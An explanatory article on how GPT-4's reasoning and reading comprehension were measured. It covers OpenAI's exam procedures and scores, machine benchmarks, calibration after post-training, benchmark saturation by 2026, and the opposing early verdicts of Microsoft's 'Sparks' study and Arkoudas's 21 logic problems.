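# How well GPT-4 could reason and read: the early claims and the independent tests

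## GPT-4 and the kinds of test it was given

GPT-4 (Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4) is a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of the chatbot ChatGPT. In a technical report published with the release, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 performed at a human level on a range of professional and academic exams. Early studies drew broad conclusions from such scores, and some researchers took them as evidence that GPT-4 could reason. Others concluded that it could not, because it got some simple problems wrong. Much of the disagreement is about what a test score can show about a system that is not a person.

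### How OpenAI trained the model

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two stages of training. In the first, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large collection of documents. This produced the base model, which continues text and, as OpenAI noted on its launch page, needed careful prompting to answer questions. In the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rated the model's answers, and further training made the kinds of answer they preferred more likely. This produced the post-trained model, the version the public used. OpenAI ran the exams on the post-trained model and most of the standard machine benchmarks on the base model, so the scores don't all come from the same model. Post-training can also affect calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated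 model gives 80% confidence to a hundred answers, about eighty of them are correct.

GPT-4's training text came from public sources such as the internet and from data that OpenAI licensed. OpenAI said it included both correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, and both weak and strong reasoning. OpenAI disclosed very little else, citing competition and safety for withholding the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation and how it assembled the data. Outside researchers therefore cannot search the training data for a given exam question. They have to infer from the model's behavior whether the data contained test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination.

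A model's training data contains almost nothing from after its training cutoff, so the cutoff helps show whether the model could have seen a test question before. For the first GPT-4 the cutoff was September 2021, though OpenAI acknowledged a small amount of later material. The model probably hadn't seen a question first published in 2022, but it may have seen one from 2019.

The model could also take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. The standard version had a window of 8,192 tokens, and a second version, open to fewer users, had one of 32,768, or about 50 pages by OpenAI's estimate. Most novels are too long for either. At launch the public could send only text. Some of the exam questions OpenAI had used included images, so outsiders could not at first fully repeat those tests.

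### Several models under one name

OpenAI kept changing what the name "GPT-4" referred to. Researchers who need a model that stays the same use a snapshot, a dated version that OpenAI promises not to alter. The snapshot from launch day is gpt-4-0314. The undated name "gpt-4" pointed to whichever version OpenAI recommended at the time, so the same code could reach gpt-4-0314 in May 2023 and gpt-4-0613 in July. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) scheduled that switch for 27 June, and OpenAI later added that a new version might do worse on some tasks even if it improved on most. OpenAI's own exam results came from earlier snapshots, dated 1 March 2023 for multiple-choice questions, 23 February 2023 for written answers and 16 December 2022 for a biology olympiad.

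Two later models cause more confusion. In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo as the next generation of GPT-4, with more recent knowledge and room for over 300 pages of text in a prompt. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) announced a newly trained model, a single network for text, images and sound. OpenAI said it matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code.

| Snapshot | Usual name | Released | Training cutoff | Context window (tokens) |
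|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | GPT-4 | March 2023 | September 2021 | 8,192 |
| gpt-4-0613 | GPT-4 | June 2023 | September 2021 | 8,192 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | April 2023 | 128,000 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | December 2023 | 128,000 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | GPT-4o | May 2024 | October 2023 | 128,000 |

Microsoft's and OpenAI's documentation makes it easy for studies to confuse the versions of GPT-4. Microsoft's catalog entry *gpt-4* covers five versions, with training-data cutoffs from September 2021 to December 2023. OpenAI's model page *GPT-4* gives December 2023 as the cutoff but lists only the two snapshots from early 2023. That date is probably a mistake, since it belongs to the last GPT-4 Turbo. An exam question published in early 2022 was very likely absent from the training data of gpt-4-0613 but may have been in that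 of GPT-4 Turbo, so readers of a study that reports only "GPT-4" may be unable to tell whether the test was fair. The plain name properly belongs to the March and June 2023 snapshots, which OpenAI withdrew in 2026 on the schedule in its *Deprecations* page.

### Exams, benchmarks and experiments

Researchers have tested GPT-4 with exams written for people, with benchmarks built for machines and with experiments designed to isolate one ability.

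Many thousands of people have taken exams such as the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, so a raw score can be converted into a percentile, the share of a stated group of test-takers who scored lower. GPT-4's LSAT score of 163, for instance, was at about the 88th percentile. The same score will have a lower percentile among people who passed an exam than among everyone who sat it. When an exam has only a few grades, each grade covers a range of percentiles. About 15% of students get the top grade in Advanced Placement Biology, an American high-school exam, so a top grade there means anything from the 85th percentile to the 100th.

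The drawback of these exams is that they were designed for people. An examiner can usually assume that a person who solves the hard problems could also solve the easy ones, but that assumption isn't safe for a language model. A model has also been trained on far more text than any person has read, and that text may include the exam questions or similar ones.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually with answers that a program can check, which lets researchers compare many systems cheaply. MMLU, one of the best known, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects; GSM-8K consists of grade-school math problems in words. Multiple-choice benchmarks report accuracy, the percentage of right answers. Where the answer is a short piece of free text, many report an F1 score, which measures how far the model's words overlap with those of a reference answer. It combines precision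 (P), the share of the model's words that are in the reference, with recall (R), the share of the reference's words that the model produced:

F1 = 100 × 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference answer is "chief engineer" and the model writes "chief railway engineer", then P is 2/3, R is 1 and the F1 score is 80. The model loses points for adding "railway" whether or not it is accurate. Word overlap is only a rough measure of correctness, and a correct paraphrase can score zero. Another weakness is that most benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in the next model's training data.

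Experiments usually compare two versions of a task that differ in one respect. A counterfactual task, for example, is a familiar task with one rule changed. In ordinary arithmetic, 15 + 26 is 41. In base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, it is 42. The procedure is otherwise the same, so a model that has learned how to carry should manage both, while a model that relies on having seen many ordinary sums should do much worse in base 9. The gap between the two scores matters more than either score alone. Such comparisons can reveal more than an exam about why a model succeeds or fails, but the tasks are often small and artificial. The changed version may also be harder for some incidental reason, for people as well as machines.

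### What the prompt contributes

Every score depends on the prompt, the text given to the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, set out the usual terms. A few-shot prompt includes some solved examples before the question, a one-shot prompt includes one, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. One few-shot prompt in *The Prompt Report* (2024) contains an instruction to translate English into French, the pairs "sea otter" / "loutre de mer" and "peppermint" / "menthe poivrée", and then the word "cheese" for the model to translate. The examples do not retrain the model, but they can change its score. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

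A prompt can also draw out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Suppose the question is how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. A direct answer is "11". A chain of thought would be "Roger started with 5 balls; 2 cans of 3 make 6; 5 + 6 = 11". *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) explains that researchers get such answers by adding the steps between the question and answer in each example of a few-shot prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that eight such examples were enough for Google's PaLM model to set a new record on GSM-8K, ahead of a version of GPT-3 given extra training for the task.

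OpenAI combined the two techniques for GPT-4's multiple-choice exams. The prompt contained solved questions with explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. A low score under a bare prompt may therefore understate what a model can do, and two studies with different prompts may disagree without either being wrong. A plausible chain of thought is not reliable evidence of ability either, since a model can write sound steps and a wrong answer, or flawed steps and a right one. Unlike later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, GPT-4 was not trained to work through long chains of thought before answering.

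### Reasoning and reading

Reasoning, as a working definition, is deriving what follows from given information. Reading comprehension is answering from what a text says and implies. The definitions leave open what goes on inside the reader, and so can apply to a person or a program. They are also hard to test separately, as a question in the style of the LSAT shows:

> A library extends its opening hours only in months when it hires extra staff. It never hires extra staff in a month when its roof is under repair. The library extended its hours in March. Which of the following must be true?
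>
> (A) The library hires extra staff in every month when its roof is not under repair.
> (B) The roof was not under repair in March.
> (C) The library extends its hours whenever it hires extra staff.
> (D) The library extended its hours in April.
> (E) The roof did not need repair in March.

The answer is B. Longer hours in March mean that the library had hired extra staff, and extra staff mean that the roof was not under repair. This two-step derivation depends on the word "only". A reader who takes "only in months when" to mean "in all months when" may choose C and cannot derive B, however good their logic. Someone who confuses a roof under repair with a roof that needs repair may choose E, while someone who reads every word correctly but reverses the second rule may choose A. A wrong answer could therefore come from a failure of reading or reasoning, and a right answer might be a lucky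 guess between two options. One way to test the two abilities separately is to ask for a restatement of each rule, and to set the same problem in symbols, with no prose to misread.

Some test designers deliberately combine reading and reasoning. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is a reading benchmark of 96,000 questions that require a system to find information in a paragraph and then add, count or sort it. Programs had by then matched people on the most popular reading datasets, but on DROP the best systems reached an F1 score of 32.7, against 96.4 for human experts. Dua and colleagues argued that these operations require a fuller understanding of the paragraph, which makes them part of reading. They could equally be called reasoning, and OpenAI labeled the benchmark "Reading comprehension & arithmetic" when it tested GPT-4.

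### From a score to an ability

Inferring from GPT-4's high scores that it reasons and reads well takes several steps, each of which could fail. The section named in parentheses examines the premise.

1. The score is correct: the model earned those points under the conditions stated (*What the technical report measured and admitted*).
2. The comparison with people is fair (*Comparison with human test-takers and the bar exam*).
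3. The questions were new to the model (*Whether the model had seen the questions*).
4. The skill survives a change in the wording or rules of the task (*Whether a skill survives a change in the task*).
5. The skill holds when a problem needs many steps (*Problems that need many steps*).
6. The model answered from an understanding of the text, whether a paragraph or a book (*Understanding a short passage* and *Reading long documents and whole books*).
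7. Another researcher who repeats the test gets the same result (*Whether the results can be repeated*).
8. Therefore the model has the ability (*What the evidence supports*).

*Early verdicts that GPT-4 could, or could not, reason* covers researchers who reached one conclusion or the other before most of this evidence existed.

The argument is not a proof, and some of its premises matter more than others. If the second is false, GPT-4 may still have answered most of the questions correctly, and only the claim about its rank among people is undermined. It is more serious if the third is false, because a high score could then reflect memory. The fourth and fifth can be partly true. A skill that works only on familiar problems, or only for three steps, is still a skill, but a narrower one than the exam result suggests.

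Claims that GPT-4 lacks an ability need similar care. A model may fail a test because the prompt was poor, the question was ambiguous or the researcher used a weaker snapshot. Failing one version of a task also does not show that the model would fail every version.

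## What the technical report measured and admitted

Judging GPT-4's abilities by its scores means assuming that it earned those scores under the stated conditions. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because OpenAI ran most of the tests itself and did not release its sets of exam questions. The report's appendices do describe the methods in some detail, and they show that some scores are solid while others depend heavily on a choice that OpenAI could have made differently.

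### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI took its questions from recent official exams that were open to the public, or from commercial practice books for 2022–2023. Collaborators at Casetext, a legal technology company, and CodeX, a Stanford research center, ran the bar exam. On multiple-choice sections, each question went through four steps:

1. OpenAI wrote a few-shot prompt with solved questions from a similar exam, each with a model explanation and the correct letter. Its published example, for AP Art History, has five.
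2. The new question and its options followed.
3. GPT-4 wrote one explanation, at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature sets how much chance enters the choice of each token. At 0 the model always takes the most probable one, and at higher settings it sometimes takes another.
4. A program extracted the letter of the answer from the explanation.

For some exams, the fourth step instead had the model write its explanation and then choose a letter separately, at temperature 0. This happened with GPT-4 on the biology olympiad and with GPT-3.5 on every exam, so the two models did not always take a test in the same way. OpenAI attributed this to mismatched code that it found only after the tests, and believed the effect was minimal.

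Since GPT-4 wrote only one explanation per question, luck played some part in every score. The quantitative section of the GRE, an American admission test for graduate schools, shows how much a few answers can matter. OpenAI converted the share of right answers to the GRE scale with the official formula:

score = 130 + 40 × accuracy

GPT-4 got 33 of 40 questions right, for a score of 163, at about the 80th percentile. Two more right answers would have put it at about the 85th percentile, and two fewer at about the 75th.

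OpenAI obtained the multiple-choice sections in pairs so that it could avoid tuning its method on the questions used for the final score. It adjusted the prompt and settings on one exam, then ran the other once for the score. But it had no practice paper for the biology olympiad or for a set of self-assessment questions for doctors, so it reused the settings that had worked for AP Biology. It also reran two mathematics competitions after finding a bug that had cut the model's answers short.

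For written answers, OpenAI used a simpler procedure. It gave the model the question as a plain instruction and took a single response at a temperature of 0.6, without tuning the procedure, because human grading was slow. One or two outside contractors with experience in grading such essays marked those for the GRE, the SAT (a college admission test) and six AP subjects. OpenAI did not say whether the contractors knew that a program had written the essays. The prompt for these essays also included one top-scoring GRE essay to keep the model from writing too briefly. OpenAI graded the more technical answers itself, using the official rubrics.

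When a written question included a diagram, OpenAI described it in words for GPT-4, so a person had already done part of the work of reading it. The written and multiple-choice answers came from different snapshots of the model, so a combined AP score mixes results from two slightly different models.

*ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) reports that the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT earned 24 of 40 points on a university exam, level with the average student and 3.5 points above the GPT-3.5 version. The graders knew which answers were GPT-4's, which makes the score a little less reliable. The result supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, but the gain was far smaller than on the bar exam, where OpenAI reported a jump from about the 10th percentile to about the 90th.

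### The exam results

The exam results below, all from OpenAI, range from GPT-4's best to its worst. The bar exam percentile is disputed, for reasons given in *Comparison with human test-takers and the bar exam*.

| Exam | GPT-4 score | GPT-4 percentile | GPT-3.5 score | GPT-3.5 percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA Biology Olympiad semifinal (USABO) | 87/150 | 99th–100th | 43/150 | 31st–33rd |
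| Uniform Bar Exam | 298/400 | about 90th | 213/400 | about 10th |
| LSAT | 163 | about 88th | 149 | about 40th |
| GRE Quantitative | 163/170 | about 80th | 147/170 | about 25th |
| AP Calculus BC | 4/5 | 43rd–59th | 1/5 | 0–7th |
| AMC 12 (mathematics competition) | 60/150 | 45th–66th | 30/150 | 4th–8th |
| AMC 10 (mathematics competition) | 30/150 | 6th–12th | 36/150 | 10th–19th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 392 | below 5th | 260 | below 5th |
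| Leetcode, easy (programming) | 31/41 | not given | 12/41 | not given |
| Leetcode, medium | 21/80 | not given | 8/80 | not given |
| Leetcode, hard | 3/45 | not given | 0/45 | not given |

OpenAI claimed "human-level performance on the majority of these professional and academic exams" but did not define "human-level". If it means doing better than the median test-taker, the claim holds, provided that the comparison groups are fair. Of the 26 exams for which OpenAI gave a percentile, GPT-4 was clearly in the upper half on 20 and clearly in the lower half on four. On the other two, AP Calculus BC and AMC 12, its range included the median. The report's abstract also says that GPT-4 was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", which many accounts of the exam scores left out.

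GPT-4 earned 58% of the points on the biology olympiad, which put it in the 99th percentile because the exam is very hard for people. It did poorly on AMC 10, a math competition for students in tenth grade and below, where it got 5 of 25 questions right. Each question has five options, so random guessing would produce the same result on average. GPT-4's score of 30 was also lower than the 37.5 a student would get for leaving every question blank, since the competition gives 1.5 points for each blank answer.

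GPT-4 did better on AMC 12, with 10 right answers out of 25, even though that test is meant for older students. The difference could be luck, because each test is short and OpenAI took only one explanation per question. Neither score shows much on its own, but together they suggest that GPT-4 was weak at competition mathematics in early 2023, even though it could answer most of the questions on ordinary school exams.

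Good recall of facts and poor reasoning could explain some of GPT-4's results, but not easily its LSAT score. GPT-4 did best on biology, which has many facts to know, and worst on contests that require a new solution to each problem. Its Leetcode results also fit this explanation, since its success rate fell from 76% on easy problems to 26% on medium ones and 7% on hard ones. But the LSAT requires very little outside knowledge, and GPT-4 answered 76 of its 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. Recall of the questions themselves might account for that (*Whether the model had seen the questions*).

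### Why the Codeforces rating was so low

The Codeforces result, which looks like the worst failure in the table, is partly a product of the method. Codeforces is a website that holds programming contests and rates participants using Elo, a system borrowed from chess. A person's rating rises when they do better than expected from their rating and falls when they do worse.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on ten recent contests of about six problems each and allowed it ten attempts at each problem. It then applied the rating adjustment repeatedly until the rating stopped changing, as if the model kept entering the same contest with the same result. It simulated each contest 100 times and averaged the ratings.

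In about half of the simulations the model solved nothing. Repeatedly solving nothing keeps lowering the rating, so each of those simulations ended at 0. If half of GPT-4's own simulations ended at 0, the rest must have averaged about 780 to produce its overall rating of 392. Its best rating on a single contest was about 1,300.

Real participants almost never have ratings near 0. *CodeElo* (2025), a later programming benchmark, lists the percentiles of human Codeforces ratings in November 2024, and even the 1st percentile is 348. A rating of 780 is at about the 29th percentile, and 1,300 is at about the 67th. GPT-4's rating of 392 is at about the 11th, where OpenAI had written "below 5th", though the mix of users may have changed since early 2023. The rating exaggerates how badly GPT-4 compared with people, but GPT-4 was still a weak contest programmer, since it often failed every problem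 in a contest with ten tries at each.

### Machine benchmarks

OpenAI ran the standard benchmarks on the base model. The last column below shows the best earlier system for each benchmark, counting systems that had extra training for it.

| Benchmark | What it asks | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | 86.4% | 70.0% | 75.2% |
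| HellaSwag | Which sentence best continues an account of an everyday event | 95.3% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| ARC (AI2 Reasoning Challenge) | Grade-school science questions, from the harder of two sets | 96.3% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun or blank in a sentence refers to | 87.5% | 81.6% | 85.1% |
| HumanEval | Writing short functions in the programming language Python | 67.0% | 48.1% | 65.8% |
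| GSM-8K | Grade-school math problems in words | 92.0% | 57.1% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 beat every earlier system on these six. DROP, which the section *Understanding a short passage* covers, was the only benchmark where a specialized system stayed ahead. This was impressive in 2023 because the same base model took every test with at most 25 solved examples in the prompt, while the systems it beat often had special training.

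The percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing would score higher on some tests than on others. WinoGrande builds on an older kind of puzzle, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy, and if "big" becomes "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. Each WinoGrande question has two options, so guessing would score 50%, compared with 25% on MMLU, which has four. GPT-4's 87.5% on WinoGrande is therefore closer to chance than its 86.4% on MMLU.

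MMLU is mostly a test of knowledge. One of its astronomy questions asks why the sky is blue, and a model that has read the explanation many times can pick the option about short wavelengths without deriving anything. OpenAI also machine-translated the benchmark into 26 languages. In 24 of them, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 did better than the best earlier result in English. Memory of the English wording can't explain this. But a fact learned in English may be just as useful in Welsh, so the result is better evidence of how widely GPT-4 could apply its knowledge than of how well it could reason.

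GSM-8K is closer to a test of reasoning, since most of its problems take several steps of arithmetic. To improve GPT-4's mathematics, OpenAI included part of the benchmark's training set in the model's training data, along with problems from a harder collection called MATH. This is legitimate, since the training set is separate from the test set, but it means GPT-4 had been trained on problems of the same type. OpenAI recommended treating the score as "something in-between true few-shot transfer and full benchmark-specific tuning".

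The comparison with GPT-3.5 may also be uneven. OpenAI's table lists a chain-of-thought prompt for GPT-4 and an ordinary five-example prompt for GPT-3.5. If those labels are accurate, some of the 35-point gap came from the difference in prompts, because writing out the steps helps a lot on this kind of problem.

### Predicting scores, and Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI tried to predict some of GPT-4's results before it had finished training the model. This matters to the question of reasoning because a steady trend from small models to large ones would show whether a weakness is likely to last. For HumanEval, OpenAI fitted this relation to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training computation:

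−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

Here C is the amount of computation, E is the average over a set of problems, the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are positive constants estimated from the smaller models. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks toward zero and the pass rate rises toward 100%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

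Other abilities did not follow such a neat curve. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public competition, had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a person was right to take a bet. Suppose a man plays a game with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and he wins. His expected result was a loss of $89, so he was wrong to play even though he won. The prompt first shows solved examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose. A model can therefore learn the wrong rule, that a bet was right if it paid off, and fail when a bad bet wins or a good bet loses.

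OpenAI reported that larger models had been more likely to make this mistake, but that GPT-4 reversed the trend. From the earlier models alone, one could have concluded that more training made this kind of reasoning worse and would continue to do so. The reversal is a reason not to treat one model's failure as a permanent limit. However, OpenAI showed the result for only one of the competition's tasks, and GPT-4 might not have succeeded on the others.

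### What post-training changed

The exam scores came from the post-trained model and the benchmark scores from the base model. To check whether the two differed in ability, OpenAI gave both 28 multiple-choice tests. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the ability to pass exams came mainly from the first stage of training, when the model learned to predict text.

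The averages hide large differences on individual tests. After post-training, the AP Microeconomics score fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, while the AP Chemistry score rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. The post-trained model did better on 13 tests and worse on 15. Some of this is probably noise, since the fall in microeconomics amounts to four answers out of 30. OpenAI left written answers out of the comparison because it thought its prompts probably favored the model trained to follow instructions.

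OpenAI saw a large improvement after post-training on at least one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses the truth over a popular falsehood. The base model was only slightly better at this than GPT-3.5. After post-training, GPT-4 correctly rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks, but it failed on a question that asked for the surname of a rock singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor. It chose Presley, whose father was not an actor, instead of Perkins. The popular association seems to have outweighed the detail about the father.

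GPT-4's calibration got worse after post-training. OpenAI measured this on part of MMLU by taking the probability that the model assigned to each of the letters A to D, grouping these probabilities into bands, and checking how often the answers in each band were correct. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy. The two diverged significantly afterward, even though the model did about as well on exams as before. A plausible reason is that people rated the answers for how good they seemed, so training did little to reward accurate probabilities.

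A model's probabilities can still be useful after it loses some calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4's probabilities on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence. Because the comparison is between two models, it can't show how much calibration GPT-4 lost in post-training. The result also applies only to multiple-choice questions. Chatbot users see no probabilities when they read a long answer, and researchers had no settled way to measure the calibration of such an answer.

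### The limitations OpenAI conceded

OpenAI was more cautious about GPT-4's reasoning than the exam results might suggest. It described the model as "not fully reliable" and said that it invented facts. OpenAI also listed faults that bear directly on reasoning:

- GPT-4 sometimes made "simple reasoning errors" that seemed out of keeping with its competence in so many fields.
- It could be "confidently wrong in its predictions", and it did not take care to double-check its work where a mistake was likely.
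- It could be "overly gullible in accepting obviously false statements from a user".
- On hard problems it could fail in the ways that people do, for example by writing code with security flaws.

These admissions are consistent with the scores. A model that scores 86% on MMLU still gets about one question in seven wrong, and the average doesn't show whether those questions were hard or easy. OpenAI's first admission suggests that GPT-4 got some easy questions wrong.

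Another reason GPT-4 failed to double-check its work is that it produced its answer one token at a time and had no separate stage to review it. In OpenAI's multiple-choice procedure, an early slip in the explanation would usually carry through to the chosen letter. A prompt asking GPT-4 to check its work might have caught some of these slips, so the exam scores may not show the best it could do.

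### The same benchmarks in 2026

Most of these benchmarks no longer say much about the strongest models. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are close to its ceiling and too similar to rank. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a number. They took the gap between the first and fifth best scores, s₁ and s₅, and divided it by the standard error of that gap, the amount of variation to expect from chance:

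R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation = exp(−R²)

Saturation is near 1 when the gap between the top models is small compared with the noise, and near 0 when the models are clearly different. If the best model scored 97% on a test the size of GSM-8K and the fifth best scored 95%, saturation would be about 0.83 under the default settings. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 scored 0.7 or more, the study's threshold for high saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference.

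The best models now match or exceed the human baseline on MMLU, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. Researchers had already built a harder version, MMLU-Pro, with ten options per question. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored 9 percentage points apart on it, compared with about 1 point on the original. By early 2026 the top 15 models all scored at least 87% on MMLU-Pro too, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 91.2%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has since replaced MMLU-Pro and two other saturated tests in its evaluations, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported.

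HellaSwag scores had almost no room to improve even in 2023. People get about 95% of its questions right, according to *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026), and GPT-4 scored 95.3%. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), a much newer model scored 95.5%. That model scored 91.4% on WinoGrande, about four points above GPT-4.

A different problem with GSM-8K is that about 5% of its questions are invalid, according to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). Some are ambiguously worded, for example, and others have a wrong answer in the key. Such errors hardly matter when models score 57%, but they can decide the ranking when models score over 90%. DeepSeek-R1 was third from the bottom in one comparison but rose to second place after researchers corrected the questions. GPT-4's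 92.0% corresponds to about 106 wrong answers out of 1,319 questions. If 5% of the questions are invalid, that is about 66, so some of the answers marked wrong may well have been due to faults in the test.

Stanford HAI reported a much higher rate of invalid questions on GSM-8K, 42%, but it misread the study by Truong and colleagues. They used statistics to flag the most suspicious questions and had experts check the top 50, of which 21 (42%) were invalid. The figure therefore measures how well the method finds faulty questions, not how common they are in the whole benchmark.

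Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) went further and said that reasoning tests of the usual kind (text-only, easy to grade, and doable by an expert within a few hours) are obsolete. It mentioned one GSM-8K question that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong, though the question is something of a trick and people get it wrong too. Such cases are becoming harder to find, and Epoch AI doubted that they matter much in practice.

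The old benchmarks are still useful for smaller models. Developers of base models were still reporting them in the second half of 2026, for instance in *TuringLLM* (2026) and *Think Twice* (2026). The open base models compared in *Think Twice* scored from 23% to 86% on GSM-8K. On MMLU, with five examples in the prompt as in OpenAI's test, they scored from 43% to 77%, below the 86.4% that GPT-4's base model scored in 2023.

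## Early verdicts that GPT-4 could, or could not, reason

Within five months of GPT-4's release, researchers had published two opposite verdicts on it. In March 2023, a team at Microsoft Research reported that it showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. In August, Konstantine Arkoudas's *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) called it "utterly incapable of reasoning". Both the team and Arkoudas relied largely on problems they had written or chosen themselves, which weakened both verdicts.

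### Microsoft's "sparks"

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a Microsoft study by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, started from a 1994 definition of intelligence that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. The team gave GPT-4 tasks in fields including mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology, and concluded that one could reasonably view it as an early and incomplete AGI. They also reported weaknesses in planning and arithmetic, which they attributed to the model writing one token after another without looking ahead.

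Critics objected that the evidence consisted mostly of chosen examples. One task was to prove in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The proof is in many textbooks, so only the verse was new. In *GPTEval*, a survey of early studies, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) noted that Bubeck's team had based its conclusion about GPT-4's grasp of the physical world on a small number of its own tasks. The survey also shows how much results can depend on the choice of example. In the Sally-Anne test, a child must predict where Sally will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. One researcher found that ChatGPT failed a variant of this test, while Bubeck's team found that it passed a similar one.

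Outsiders also couldn't repeat the tests. Bubeck's team at Microsoft used a text-only version that OpenAI was still developing and that the public never had access to. Anyone who got a worse answer from the released GPT-4 could not tell whether the difference was due to luck or to the version used. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI.

Despite these objections, a model's success on a new problem is real, however the researcher chose the problem. But a collection of successes can't show how often the model would succeed on similar problems, and a claim of general ability depends on that rate.

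### Arkoudas's definition and his 21 problems

Arkoudas posted his paper in July 2023 and revised it in August. He did not rule out that a language model could someday reason. He thought it implausible that one would match an ordinary engineer, but considered this an empirical question to settle one system at a time.

Arkoudas defined reasoning as making arguments and, more importantly, justifying them. An argument's premises entail its conclusion if there is no possible situation in which they are all true and the conclusion is false. He tested only deduction, where this standard applies, because induction (generalizing from cases) and abduction (inferring the best explanation) have no equally exact standard. He counted calculation and the search for counterexamples as part of deduction.

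On this definition, the reasoner has to derive the correct answer through steps that each preserve truth. Most of OpenAI's exam results are therefore weak evidence of reasoning, since a multiple-choice score depends only on the chosen answers. Arkoudas instead read GPT-4's explanations line by line, pointed out mistakes and asked for corrections.

His problems ranged from multiplying two four-digit numbers to proving that a small compiler (a program that translates code) works correctly. He said he had made up most of them and altered the familiar ones so that GPT-4 could not rely on memory. By his count, GPT-4 solved none of the 21 problems.

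### Three of the problems

The easiest of Arkoudas's problems to follow is about a stack of five blocks. The second from the top is green and the fourth is not. Arkoudas asked GPT-4 to prove or disprove that some green block sits directly on a block that is not green. The claim is true whatever color the third block is. If the third block is green, it sits on the fourth, which is not green. If it is not green, the second block, which is green, sits on it.

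GPT-4 tried two ways of coloring the stack. In one, the third block was not green, and GPT-4 correctly found the claim held. In the other, every block but the fourth was green. GPT-4 said the claim failed there, overlooking the green third block on top of the fourth. It concluded that the premises did not settle the question.

Arkoudas considered this a fundamental mistake of method, because a proof has to cover every possible case and GPT-4 had looked at two. That seems too harsh on the first answer. To show that premises leave a question open, one needs a case in which the claim is true and another in which it is false, and GPT-4 was trying to give both. The method was sound, but GPT-4 checked the second case incorrectly. The criticism fits its next answer better. After Arkoudas pointed out the oversight, GPT-4 said the claim was proved because it held in both colorings, without explaining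 why those two were enough.

A longer puzzle asks who killed Aunt Agatha. The killer lives in her mansion, where the only residents are Agatha, the butler and Charles. A killer always hates the victim and is never richer than the victim. Charles hates no one that Agatha hates, and Agatha hates everyone except the butler. The butler hates everyone Agatha hates, and also everyone who is not richer than Agatha. No one hates everyone. The solution takes five steps:

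1. Agatha hates everyone except the butler, so she hates herself and Charles.
2. Charles therefore does not hate Agatha, and cannot be the killer.
3. The butler hates Agatha and Charles, because Agatha does. He can't also hate himself, or he would hate everyone.
4. He would hate himself if he were not richer than Agatha. So he is richer, and cannot be the killer.
5. Agatha killed herself.

GPT-4 got through the second step, but then inferred from "no one hates everyone" that Agatha must not hate herself. This doesn't follow, since the butler is already someone she doesn't hate, and it contradicts what GPT-4 had written a few lines earlier. GPT-4 named the butler as the killer. Much later in the conversation, it accepted Arkoudas's statement that the butler was richer than Agatha, but still named him as the killer in the same answer.

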